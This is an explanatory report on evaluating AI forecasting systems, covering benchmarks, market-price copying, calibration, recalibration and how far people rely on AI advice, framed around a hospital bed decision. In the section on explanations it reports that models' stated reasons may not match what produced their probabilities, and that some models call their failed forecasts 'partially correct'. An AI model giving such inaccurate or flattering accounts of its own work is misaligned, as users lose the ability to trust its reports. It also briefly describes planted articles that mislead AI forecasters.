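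These are fair objections, but they don't show that superforecasters are still ahead. The human benchmark is the median of about eight answers per question, so it already has some of the benefits of a group, though not discussion. Good Judgment says that language models haven't matched superforecasters in its client work, but calls the sample small and gives no scores. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would settle part of the argument, but no results seem to be public yet.

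Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared AI systems with its own team of professional forecasters on the same live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led in all six comparisons, but the gap has almost disappeared. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the team of the best bots trailed by 11.3, 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points in four successive quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025. It trailed by 1.25 points in spring and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer gap has a two-sided p-value of 0.935, so it is almost no evidence that either side was better.

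The professionals took the top four places in the individual rankings and six of the top ten. The average AI forecaster is also much worse than the best. A team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below the professionals. A hospital that buys a system because "AI now matches the best humans" could easily get one of the weaker systems.

Then, on 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth places in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition open to people and programs. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. The scoring rewarded forecasters for being close to the right answer for longer, which probably helps a program that can check the news all day.

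The forecaster Robert de Neufville compares such tournaments to exhibition matches in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). His caution carries some weight because he works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. He also thinks AI systems are now close to skilled human forecasters, though a year earlier he wrote that they couldn't compete. The live evidence supports his newer view, since the best systems are roughly level with very good human forecasters on short-term public questions. Nobody has shown convincingly which side is ahead.

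For most users, it is more useful to compare an AI forecaster with the methods they would otherwise use than with superforecasters. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, so a hospital is unlikely to buy one every week. It would otherwise use the ward manager's estimate, an admissions model or the long-run average, so an AI forecaster has to beat those.

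### Copying the market price

On ForecastBench, an AI system can do fairly well on market questions without any forecasting ability of its own. The prompt for each question includes the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so the system can simply repeat the traders' estimate.

Dominus calculated how well such a copier would do on the benchmark's Brier Index, which converts a Brier score *B* to 100 × (1 − √*B*). Higher is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The table shows the results for market questions in August 2026.

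| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A copier that repeats the price in the prompt | 70.93 |
| A copier that repeats the price on the day the forecast is due | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Most of the test models' advantage over a forecaster who always says 50% comes from seeing the price, and they would have done even better by repeating that price unchanged. On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries scored no higher than 70.93, the score a forecaster would get by copying the price.

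Dominus also tested whether each entry's difference from the market price could be due to chance. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus says the forecasters were given this price, but the method uses the price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the one in their prompts and more accurate. Some of the 442 may therefore have done as well as the price they were given. The newer price is still a reasonable standard for a system that can search the web, because the system could have looked it up.

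The two best forecasters, Cassi and the superforecasters, did seem to beat the price on the due date when each was tested separately (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that separate tests are fair because other people had already singled these two out. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the price's and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better, but both differences are uncertain by about ±0.017, so Cassi's lead over the superforecasters could easily be luck.

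The analysis comes from an unknown author and hasn't been peer reviewed, but the data and code are public, so others can repeat it. Dominus says the institute had already reported the advantage of seeing the price. Alur and colleagues provide some outside support. On 76 market questions from the original benchmark, they report a Brier score of 0.096 for the price alone, which is better than the 0.109 for the best AI forecaster in the first study.

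It is harder to tell whether a particular system copies market prices. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, but that doesn't show whether Cassi copies. A high correlation is also weaker evidence of copying than it seems, because about half of the market questions had prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%, and any competent forecaster would agree with the market on most of those. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

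A better test is to hide the market price from the system. When Alur and colleagues did this, their system scored 0.085 on the 76 questions, compared with 0.096 for the price, so it wasn't simply copying the price. On a harder set from a busy prediction market, the system did worse than the price, scoring 0.126 to the price's 0.111. An average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106, better than either alone. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market can therefore still add information that the price doesn't reflect.

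Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The test was backtested from November 2024, with precautions against leakage. The system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters did better. For example, before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates.

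This is weak evidence. The Federal Reserve schedules eight of these meetings a year, so the test can have covered only about 14. If market prices imply a 92% chance of a cut, a forecaster who says 100% gets a Brier score 0.0064 better than the market's when the cut happens and 0.154 worse when it doesn't, so one failure cancels 24 successes. The superforecasters may well have had good reasons for their confidence, but a short run of correct answers can't show that.

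The hospital has no market price for the system to copy, so it should ask how the system performs when prices are hidden. A score that depends on seeing prices won't carry over to forecasts about hospital beds.

### How many forecasts are enough

Two forecasters should answer the same questions, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. For each question, subtract one forecaster's squared error from the other's. The average of these differences is the gap between their Brier scores, and the standard deviation *s* measures how much the differences vary from question to question. The number of questions needed to detect a true gap *d* is approximately:

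*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a gap where none exists to 5%. The 0.84 sets the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real gap of size *d*, to 80%. If *s* is 0.15 and *d* is 0.01, the test needs 7.84 × 0.0225 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,800 questions, and it needs four times as many if *d* is half as large.

The value of *s* depends on how often the forecasters disagree. Dominus's figures for the superforecasters and the market price imply an *s* of about 0.065, which would reduce the requirement to about 330 questions. A buyer who has both sets of forecasts can calculate *s* directly.

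The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many aren't. The 1,610 questions in the harder set that Alur and colleagues used come from 322 markets, each forecast on five dates. Someone who is wrong about a market on Monday will probably still be wrong on Thursday. If the differences within each market have a correlation of 0.8, the 1,610 questions carry about as much information as 1,610 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or 383, independent ones.

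Small tests can detect only very large gaps. The Metaculus Cup has about fifty questions and involves a good deal of luck, as Astral Codex Ten notes. With an *s* of 0.15, a fifty-question test has 80% power only for gaps of about 0.06 or more, and the gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench is just 0.034. On such a test, a forecaster who is truly better by 0.01 would beat one rival only about 68% of the time. The Cup uses a different scoring rule, so these numbers are only a rough guide. The three AI systems near the top also aren't independent evidence, because AI forecasters tend to make similar errors.

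The same arithmetic applies to the 64 live markets on which Alur and colleagues tested their system. The system beat the market price by about 0.011 without seeing that price. But with an *s* of 0.15, reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 1,500 markets.

Contests also reward gambling. Suppose ten questions all depend on an election that either party has an even chance of winning. An honest forecaster says 50% to all ten and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler answers as if one party were certain to win and scores either 0, which is perfect, or 1. The gambler's average of 0.5 is much worse, but in a large field some gambler will score 0 and win. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted structuring his answers to maximise his chance of winning. They recommend testing a forecaster over several separate periods, because a gambler is unlikely to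 be lucky in all of them.

Trading profits are even harder to interpret, because people usually hear about them only after a success. The Preseen co-founder who turned $35 into about $1.94 million multiplied his money roughly 55,000 times. A trader with no skill who bets at fair prices has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing that. If a million such traders took the necessary risks, about 18 could succeed by luck. Most traders take smaller risks, and the founder may be very skilled, but his profit alone doesn't prove that he is. A complete list of trades would be much better evidence, because a steady profit over thousands of separate bets is hard to explain by luck.

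FutureSearch's results are more modest. Hindustan Times reports a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio, and the company claims to have beaten the stock market by 25% with a different portfolio. A trader who wins 55% of even-money bets has a large advantage, but would still need about 780 independent bets for a test to reliably distinguish the results from luck. The number of bets behind FutureSearch's gains isn't reported.

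### Where a good record may not carry over

Most of the evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and nobody has been able to test modern AI forecasters over several years. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over such periods, though he has no rigorous test to support this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* mentions one study of forecasts over twenty-five years, but its forecasters were people. The evidence is therefore more relevant to a hospital deciding each week whether to open beds than to one deciding whether to build a new wing.

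AI forecasters may also do worse when data is sparse. De Neufville thinks their main advantage is that they can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis, which would take a person far longer. That advantage should shrink when there is little history to analyse, as in the first weeks of a new disease, or when the important facts aren't online. For example, a ward manager may know that two senior nurses are about to resign, but an AI forecaster won't have that information unless someone provides it.

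Forecasts of AI progress have a particularly poor record. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One example from the blog is that in summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. One possible explanation is that forecasters usually start from historical frequencies and adjust them slightly, which works badly when a technology improves unusually fast.

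Some experts see no special problem, since events with a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time. Advances in AI are also closely linked, so a long list of misses may reflect one large error rather than many independent ones, and forecasters could be too optimistic next time. Telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't seem to help. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told the blog that the system then raises all its estimates without working out what rapid progress would imply. A funder of AI safety research should therefore be wary of relying on a system's record in politics or economics.

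When no existing record fits, a user can start a new one. The hospital could collect a forecast every week without acting on it and record whether more patients arrived than the ordinary staff could look after, even in weeks when the beds were open. In the earlier 100-week example, the forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right had a Brier score 0.09 better than a constant forecast of 20%. For that difference and an *s* of about 0.26, the formula gives a trial of about 66 weeks. The trial would need to run longer than that because a wave of infections lasts several weeks, but adding other hospitals with different outbreaks could shorten it. The trial could show whether the forecaster is better than the long-run average, but choosing between two good forecasters whose scores differ by 0.01 could take one hospital more than 30 years.

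## Judging the stated probability and its explanation

A good track record shows that a system's forecasts have been accurate on average. Before the authority keeps its beds closed because of a 12% forecast, it also needs to know how often overloads have followed 12% forecasts and whether the system's reasons for the number are sound.

### How to read a calibration table

A calibration table groups past forecasts by their stated probability and shows how often the event happened in each group. This invented example covers 1,000 weekly forecasts from several hospitals, each giving the no-action risk.

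| Stated probability | Forecasts | Average forecast | Overloads | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 600 | 5% | 30 | 5% |
| 10–20% | 100 | 15% | 30 | 30% |
| 20–40% | 150 | 30% | 45 | 30% |
| 40–60% | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| Over 60% | 50 | 80% | 40 | 80% |

Every row matches except the one for 10–20%, where overloads were twice as common as the forecasts implied.

Researchers often reduce such a table to one number, the expected calibration error. This is the average gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency in each row, weighted by the number of forecasts in the row. Here the only gap is 15 points and affects a tenth of the forecasts, so the error is 1.5 points, which looks excellent. But the gap lies just below the 20% decision threshold, so the authority would keep the beds closed in all 100 of those weeks. That would cost an average of 3 units a week,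 when opening them would have cost 2.5, so a fault that adds only 1.5 points to the calibration error wastes 50 units.

A row can also match overall when its forecasts are too low for some weeks and too high for others. Suppose a system gives a 15% chance of overload in each of 100 winter weeks and 100 summer weeks, and overloads follow in 27 of the winter weeks and 3 of the summer weeks. The total is 30 overloads in 200 weeks, exactly 15%, but the authority should have opened the beds all winter. The authority should therefore ask for separate tables for the seasons, wards or diseases that matter to it.

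A small group of forecasts is weak evidence about calibration. If 30 overloads follow 100 forecasts of 15%, the true frequency probably lies between about 22% and 40%, so the forecasts were too low. If 6 overloads follow 20 such forecasts, the range is about 15% to 52%, and the forecasts could have been right. Metaculus had this problem when it checked its human crowd's forecasts on 64 questions about AI. It drew a 50% confidence interval around the observed frequency in each group, and about half of the intervals included the stated probability. A perfectly calibrated crowd would produce that result, but a somewhat miscalibrated one could too. Metaculus didn't claim to know which kind of crowd it had.

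### Four common faults

Each figure in the next table shows how often an event would happen when its forecast probability is the one at the top of the column. The numbers are illustrative.

| Fault | After 1% | After 20% | After 50% | After 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 6% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Hedging towards 50% | under 0.1% | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Tilt towards "yes" | 0.5% | 10% | 31% | 64% |
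| Underestimated rare events | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. Its low forecasts then understate the risk, and the hospital leaves its beds closed too often. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found overconfidence in all four models it tested on 300 questions from Kalshi. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5, about 30 for Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, and 40 for GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting. All four models chose the right answer between 65% and 69% of the time, so they differed mainly in how confident they were. GPT-5.2 wrote many times as much as Claude before answering, but its Brier score of 0.433 was far worse than the score from answering 50% every time.

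Four AI assistants were underconfident, however, in a live test reported in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026). They forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off, and the results they rated most likely happened more often than they predicted. The average gap was 7 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 for Grok, 11 for GPT-5.5 and 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini had the smallest gap but the worst Brier score, so calibration alone is not a good basis for choosing an assistant.

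Some of this underconfidence was probably luck. Favourites with a chance of about 48% in the betting odds won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78%, so the bookmakers looked underconfident too. The sample is also so small that, if the assistants' top picks were spread evenly over five groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still show an average gap of about 8 points between stated probabilities and results by chance.

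Alur and colleagues also found hedging in their backtests. In one example, OpenAI's o3 was asked whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. It calculated a 0.13% chance of the record being broken in any given week, or about 0.5% over the month. It then allowed for big competitions and possible errors on Wikipedia, subtracted one more point as a hedge, and answered 97%. Some allowance was reasonable because the Paris Olympics fell in that month. But a model that adds a percentage point or two to every risk to cover unknown dangers will badly overstate the small ones.

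Alur and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Averaging is another cause, and it affects human forecasts too. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* notes that an average can be too cautious even when every forecaster is well calibrated, because each may know something the others don't. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, and each finds a different, independent clue that justifies 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Someone who knew both clues would multiply the odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%, but the average is still 80%. Ten runs of one AI system probably share most of their clues, so their average needs less correction, but nobody can tell how much less without a track record.

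These findings come from different models and different kinds of question, so they don't show that AI forecasters in general are too bold or too timid. The gaps that Wang and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra don't show this either, because an average gap doesn't indicate the direction of the error. To find out which way its own system errs, the authority has to look at the rows of a table for that system.

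A tilt towards "yes" makes forecasts too high across the whole range. It can be detected by comparing the average forecast with the share of events that happened, which is usually well below half. In Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025, 20% of the yes-or-no questions ended in "yes", so a system whose forecasts averaged 35% would have been 15 percentage points too high on average. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* reports that 29% ended in "yes" among 1,499 questions that its AI agents researched in October 2025, before the outcomes were known.

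Hedging can produce the same symptom, because moving every forecast towards 50% raises the average forecast when most answers are "no". Checking the high forecasts can distinguish the two faults. Events given 80% happen more than 80% of the time if the forecaster hedges, and less than 80% of the time if it tilts towards "yes".

People have this tilt too. A forum post with *data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* found it on two forecasting sites, where it seemed to grow with the time until the outcome. To guard against it, Metaculus's standard instructions to its own bots tell them to give extra weight to the status quo. Few comparable measurements seem to exist for the newest AI forecasters, but any user with a list of past forecasts can make such a measurement in a few minutes.

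### Rare events

An average score can hide expensive mistakes about rare events. Suppose a flood has a 5% chance of reaching a hospital, evacuating costs 1 unit, and being caught by the flood costs 40. The hospital should evacuate if the risk is above 2.5%. If a forecaster says 1%, the hospital stays, and its expected cost is 2 units instead of 1. Yet the forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.0016 worse than if they had said 5%.

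Finding the fault takes a long record. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 1,000 events a 1% chance each could easily see between 4 and 17 of them happen. Scoring mistakes also matter. FutureSearch used AI agents to decide how its 1,499 questions had turned out, and an expert who checked 100 of them found two with the wrong yes-or-no answer. If 2% of all outcomes were reversed, events correctly given a 1% chance would seem to happen about 3% of the time.

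Weather models provide better evidence because they cover thousands of places every day, so even rare events leave a usable record. Traditional models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI weather models learn patterns from decades of past weather, and they are now very good at ordinary forecasts. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price and colleagues, 2025) compared Google DeepMind's GenCast with the leading physics-based system for probability forecasts, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GenCast did better on 97% of 1,320 measures and predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones, including hurricanes, more accurately.

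Record-breaking weather is harder for AI models to forecast. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the European Centre's main physics-based model with several AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The physics-based model had smaller errors for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be.

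A likely reason is that the past weather used to train a model includes no examples of a record being broken by a wide margin. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed the strongest cyclones from an AI model's training data, and the model then failed to forecast storms of the highest category. It did better when they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, which suggests that it could apply what it had learned from strong storms in other basins.

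GraphCast and Pangu-Weather are older than GenCast, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. Unlike these weather models, language models can read about a pandemic in another century and reason from it, though there is little evidence on how well that works. Still, the weather results show that a system can be the best available in most weeks and fall short in the worst one. For a wave of infections larger than any in its records, the hospital should get a second estimate from a model of how the disease spreads.

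### Correcting the number

If past forecasts were wrong in a regular way, the authority can correct new ones with a formula. The usual method is Platt scaling, which works on log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The correction is:

new log-odds = *a* + *b* × old log-odds

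The number *a* moves every forecast up or down, which corrects a tilt. If *b* is below 1, forecasts move towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. If *b* is above 1, they move away from 50%, which corrects hedging. Statistical software finds the *a* and *b* that make the past outcomes most likely. In the table of faults, the overconfident forecaster needs a *b* of 0.6, the hedger needs 1.73, and the one with a tilt needs an *a* of −0.8. No pair of numbers corrects the forecasts of the forecaster in the last row, who is wrong only about rare events.

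Suppose the hospital's record gives *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.6, and the system forecasts a 12% no-action risk. The odds are 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or 0.136, and the log-odds are −1.99. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −1.20, which corresponds to odds of 0.30 and a probability of about 23%. This exceeds the 20% threshold, so the authority should open the beds. If 23% is right, opening them saves about 0.16 units on average. Instead of correcting each forecast, the authority could open the beds whenever the system forecasts more than about 9%, which the formula converts to 20%.

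Using a correction made for another system can be worse than using none. Bridgewater's system hedges, so its correction uses a *b* of 1.73, which moves forecasts away from 50%. The hospital's system is overconfident, so its forecasts need to move toward 50%. Applying Bridgewater's *b* to the hospital's forecast of 24% would lower it to 12%, and the beds would stay closed.

A suitable correction improves forecasts modestly. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two quarterly tournaments, Brier scores improved by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. An improvement of 0.016 is about half the gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench, though that gap was measured on different questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that most winning bots recalibrate their forecasts, average several of them, and limit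 how high or low the probability can go. Such limits reduce the damage when a bot misreads one article and becomes almost certain of the wrong answer. They would do no harm in the surge-bed decision, but a lower limit of 3% would make the flood forecast useless, because every forecast would then be high enough to justify evacuation.

Recalibration can't add information. It keeps the weeks in the same order of risk, so a forecaster who can't tell dangerous weeks from quiet ones is still useless afterwards. A *b* above 1 also makes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% worse.

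A correction that worked in the past can stop working for three common reasons, the first of which is a change in the model. If the hospital's vendor moves to a well-calibrated model and the authority keeps its old formula, a correct 12% still becomes 23%. The authority then opens beds it should have left closed, at an average loss of 0.4 units a week. The change may not be obvious. Metaculus notes that the model behind the name GPT-4o changed slightly over time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore lists the exact version of every model it tests. A hospital should record the version next to each forecast and ask the vendor to run the old and new versions side by side for a while before switching.

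Corrections can also work less well on questions unlike those they were fitted to. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to questions from the same benchmark, it lowered their system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1071. When they fitted it to a different set of questions, the score fell only to 0.1104, about half the gain. A more flexible method, which can correct each part of the probability range separately, barely improved the score when fitted to that different set (0.1134). The fixed *b* that their system takes from earlier research did almost as well as the formula fitted to the same benchmark, so a sensible default can beat a formula fitted to different questions. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the standard corrections made calibration worse than no correction on 3,208 Kalshi questions that differed from the ones used for fitting. The paper's own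 method, a small language model trained to adjust the forecasts, still improved calibration on those questions, but other teams would need to repeat that result.

The third problem is a short record. Suppose the system has forecast a 12% risk for 50 past weeks, and 12 of them had overloads. That suggests a true risk of 24%, but the plausible range is about 14% to 37%, which includes risks at which the beds should stay closed. With so few cases, a cautious user might adjust the forecast only part of the way towards the corrected number. The authority also has to allow for weeks in which its own action prevented an overload, or it will fit the formula to misleading outcomes.

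### What the explanation is worth

AI forecasters usually explain their probabilities at length, and a fluent explanation can make a reader trust a forecast more than it deserves. The explanation is useful mainly because it lists claims the reader can check.

The reasons an AI gives may not be what produced its probability. Xu and colleagues point out that an AI agent's reasoning can be coherent and still not support its conclusion, which is especially hard to notice in forecasting because nobody knows the right answer yet. In the World Cup test, Gemini mentioned the betting odds in only 12% of its explanations and wrote mostly about attack, defence and recent form. Yet all four assistants' probabilities for the first-listed team correlated at 0.97 or higher with those implied by the odds. Gemini may have used the odds without mentioning them, or form and odds may contain much the same information,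 and the explanations don't show which.

A model can cite a source without following it. Claude mentioned the odds in every forecast, but 58% of its bets went against the market's favourite, and it lost 18% of the money it staked. Asking a model afterwards what went wrong is also unreliable. When their top pick had lost, Gemini called its forecast incorrect 86% of the time, but GPT-5.5 did so only 36% of the time and more often called it "partially correct".

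A reader can test a stated reason by removing it. If the system says its forecast depends on a nurses' strike, the authority can tell it to assume the union has called off the strike. If the forecast hardly moves, the strike wasn't the real reason. If the forecast does move, that only weakly supports the stated reason, since models in the Freeciv experiments also reacted to changes that made no difference.

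Errors in the evidence are easier to find. Some come from outdated or partly read sources. FutureSearch found that language models without search would write questions such as whether a space mission would launch by the end of 2025, when the agency had already moved it to 2026. Even with search, Gemini 3 Pro tended to rely on the snippets in search results without checking whether the source was acceptable. Three Gemini agents worked on all 1,499 questions and never reported that any were unanswerable, though the expert's sample suggests that about 4% were. Running the same model again therefore doesn't replace opening the source page.

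Other errors are clerical. Nostreambot was the highest-placed open-source bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, and its maker traced a loss of 80 points on one question to a mix-up of units. The winner of that tournament averaged about 19 points a question, so a mistake like that can cancel the points from four good forecasts. At a hospital, a system might read a weekly number of admissions as a daily one, and its explanation would look normal except for one figure seven times too large.

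Bot makers also report that some systems treat an open question as settled and give a near-certain answer. For example, a system might mistake last winter's report of overcrowded wards for this week's news. Metaculus tells its bots that the event in question has not happened yet. A forecast above about 95% or below about 2% is a good reason to check for this mistake, unless the event really is that predictable.

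AI forecasters read the open web, where anyone can plant false evidence, including people with money on the outcome. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) examines how planted news articles affect AI forecasts. Several pages that repeat one false claim can look like independent confirmation, so a reader should count the original sources of a claim, not the pages that repeat it. For an important decision, the hospital can limit the system to sources it already trusts, such as its own records and the public health agency's reports. This makes the system much harder to mislead, though it may miss some useful news.

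### A short check before acting

A user can catch many of these problems in about a quarter of an hour:

1. Ask the same question twice in the same words. The difference shows how much the forecast varies by chance.
2. Reword the question without changing its meaning. A much larger difference than in step 1 means that the wording is affecting the forecast.
3. Ask for the complement, here the probability that no overload happens. The two answers should add up to 100%.
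4. Open the two sources that matter most to the forecast. Check their dates and units, whether they support the claim, and whether both got it from the same place.
5. Redo any arithmetic in the explanation and see whether it leads to the stated probability.

Step 1 matters because, without a repeat run, a user could mistake variation between runs for a reaction to the news. That variation can be large. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, two runs of a forecaster built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, differed by an average of 6 points, even though each run combined five forecasts. Larger systems may be steadier.

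Language models often fail the complement test. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes forecasts for mutually exclusive outcomes that should add up to 100% but don't, and a test set with ten rules of this kind. It also reports that one winner of a Metaculus bot tournament did well by asking about related possibilities together. If the question was whether the economy would first shrink in the autumn, the bot also asked about the summer and the winter, so that the answers had to be consistent. The hospital could do the same by asking about each day of the week. The risk for the whole week can't be lower than the risk for any single day, or higher than the sum of the seven daily risks.

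Passing these tests doesn't make a forecast right, since a system that answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would pass the first three. Failing them gives the user a rough idea of how far to trust the number. Suppose the system gives an 18% risk of an overload but a 74% chance of no overload, which implies a risk of 26%. The threshold lies between the two risks. If the sources hold up and there is no time for more research, the authority can compare the possible mistakes. Keeping the beds closed when the risk is really 26% costs an extra 0.3 units on average, and opening them when it is really 18% costs an extra 0.1. With no other information, the authority should open the beds.

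## Combining the forecast with human judgement

Suppose the AI forecaster gives a 12% risk of an overload, and a check finds no errors in its sources or arithmetic. A doctor who has worked in the emergency department for ten winters puts the risk at 40%. The authority's threshold for opening the beds is 20%, so it would open them on the doctor's estimate but not on the forecaster's. If it chooses a number between the two, the decision depends on how much weight it gives each estimate.

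Reliance on a forecast is appropriate when the weight a person gives it matches its accuracy. Overreliance means giving it more weight than that, and unwarranted rejection means giving it less. The two mistakes can do equal harm. If the true risk is 30%, a manager who replaces her own correct estimate with the system's 10% keeps the beds closed, which adds 0.5 units to the average cost. A manager who keeps her own estimate of 10% when the system correctly forecasts 30% adds the same amount.

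### How far to move towards the forecast

Researchers measure reliance by the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) ÷ (first estimate − advice)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the doctor moves from 40% to 15% after seeing the system's 12%, the weight is 25 ÷ 28, or 0.89.

The best weight depends on how large the errors of each forecaster usually are. An error here is the gap between an estimate and the true risk. If neither forecaster is too high or too low on average, the variance of the errors is simply their average square. When the two sets of errors are independent, the best weight on the AI forecast is:

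*w* = doctor's error variance ÷ (doctor's error variance + AI's error variance)

If the doctor's error variance is twice the AI's, the best weight on the AI's forecast is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. The final estimate should then be about 21%, and the authority should open the beds. By moving all the way to 15%, the doctor relied on the system too much and changed the decision.

However, a doctor and an AI forecaster who read the same infection report will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, and σ_D and σ_A are the standard deviations of the doctor's and the AI's errors, the formula becomes:

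*w* = (σ_D² − ρσ_Dσ_A) ÷ (σ_D² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Dσ_A)

With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises to 0.82 and the final estimate falls to 17%, so the beds should stay closed. At a correlation of about 0.71, the best weight reaches 1 and the doctor's estimate should get no weight. The table shows the average squared error for several weights, scaled so that the AI forecaster alone has an error of 1.

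| Weight on the AI forecast | Final estimate | Squared error, independent errors | Squared error, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.33 | 31% | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| 0.67 | 21% | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.89 | 15% | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, combining their estimates can reduce the AI's squared error by a third, even though she is less accurate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is only about 5%. Her estimate is valuable mainly when she knows something that the system doesn't.

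Nobody observes the true risk, so the authority can't calculate these variances directly. It can find the weight on the AI forecast that would have given the lowest Brier score in the past. If *d* is the doctor's estimate, *a* the AI forecast and *o* the outcome (1 or 0), that weight is the sum of (*a* − *d*)(*o* − *d*) over all past weeks, divided by the sum of (*a* − *d*)². Estimating it precisely takes a long record. If the two estimates typically differ by 15 points and the combined forecast has a Brier score of about 0.15, one year of weekly forecasts leaves the weight uncertain by about ±0.7. With 500 forecasts from several hospitals, the uncertainty falls to about ±0.2. Until the authority has enough forecasts, a plain average is reasonable if neither forecaster has a clearly better record.

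### Following wrong advice

Few people calculate how much weight to give advice before they take it, and experiments show that many simply adopt what an AI system tells them. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult a language model, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always answered wrongly.

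In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people with access to it declined only 3%. When no money was at stake, people with AI gave the right answer 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for people without it, so some people with AI must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were also much more confident. With no money at stake, they averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it.

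Whether people asked for the advice made little difference. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, 1% of answers were "I don't know", compared with 35% among people who saw no advice. This matters for a hospital that plans to put a forecast on every manager's screen.

The experiments show how people react to bad advice, but not how often AI systems give it. The model was small, and newer models were often right on five of the six questions. It can be sensible to follow a system without checking when it is usually right, and Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether people with such a system also stop saying "I don't know". Film trivia also differs from forecasting, because a forecaster can express doubt through the probability. For the hospital, the nearest equivalent to saying "I don't know" is to put off the decision for a few hours while someone checks the staffing figures. A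 manager who has already been given a forecast of 12% may be less likely to do that.

Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants an AI assistant that was wrong about half the time. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, participants accepted 73.2% of the assistant's wrong answers, and access to it raised their confidence by 11.7 percentage points.

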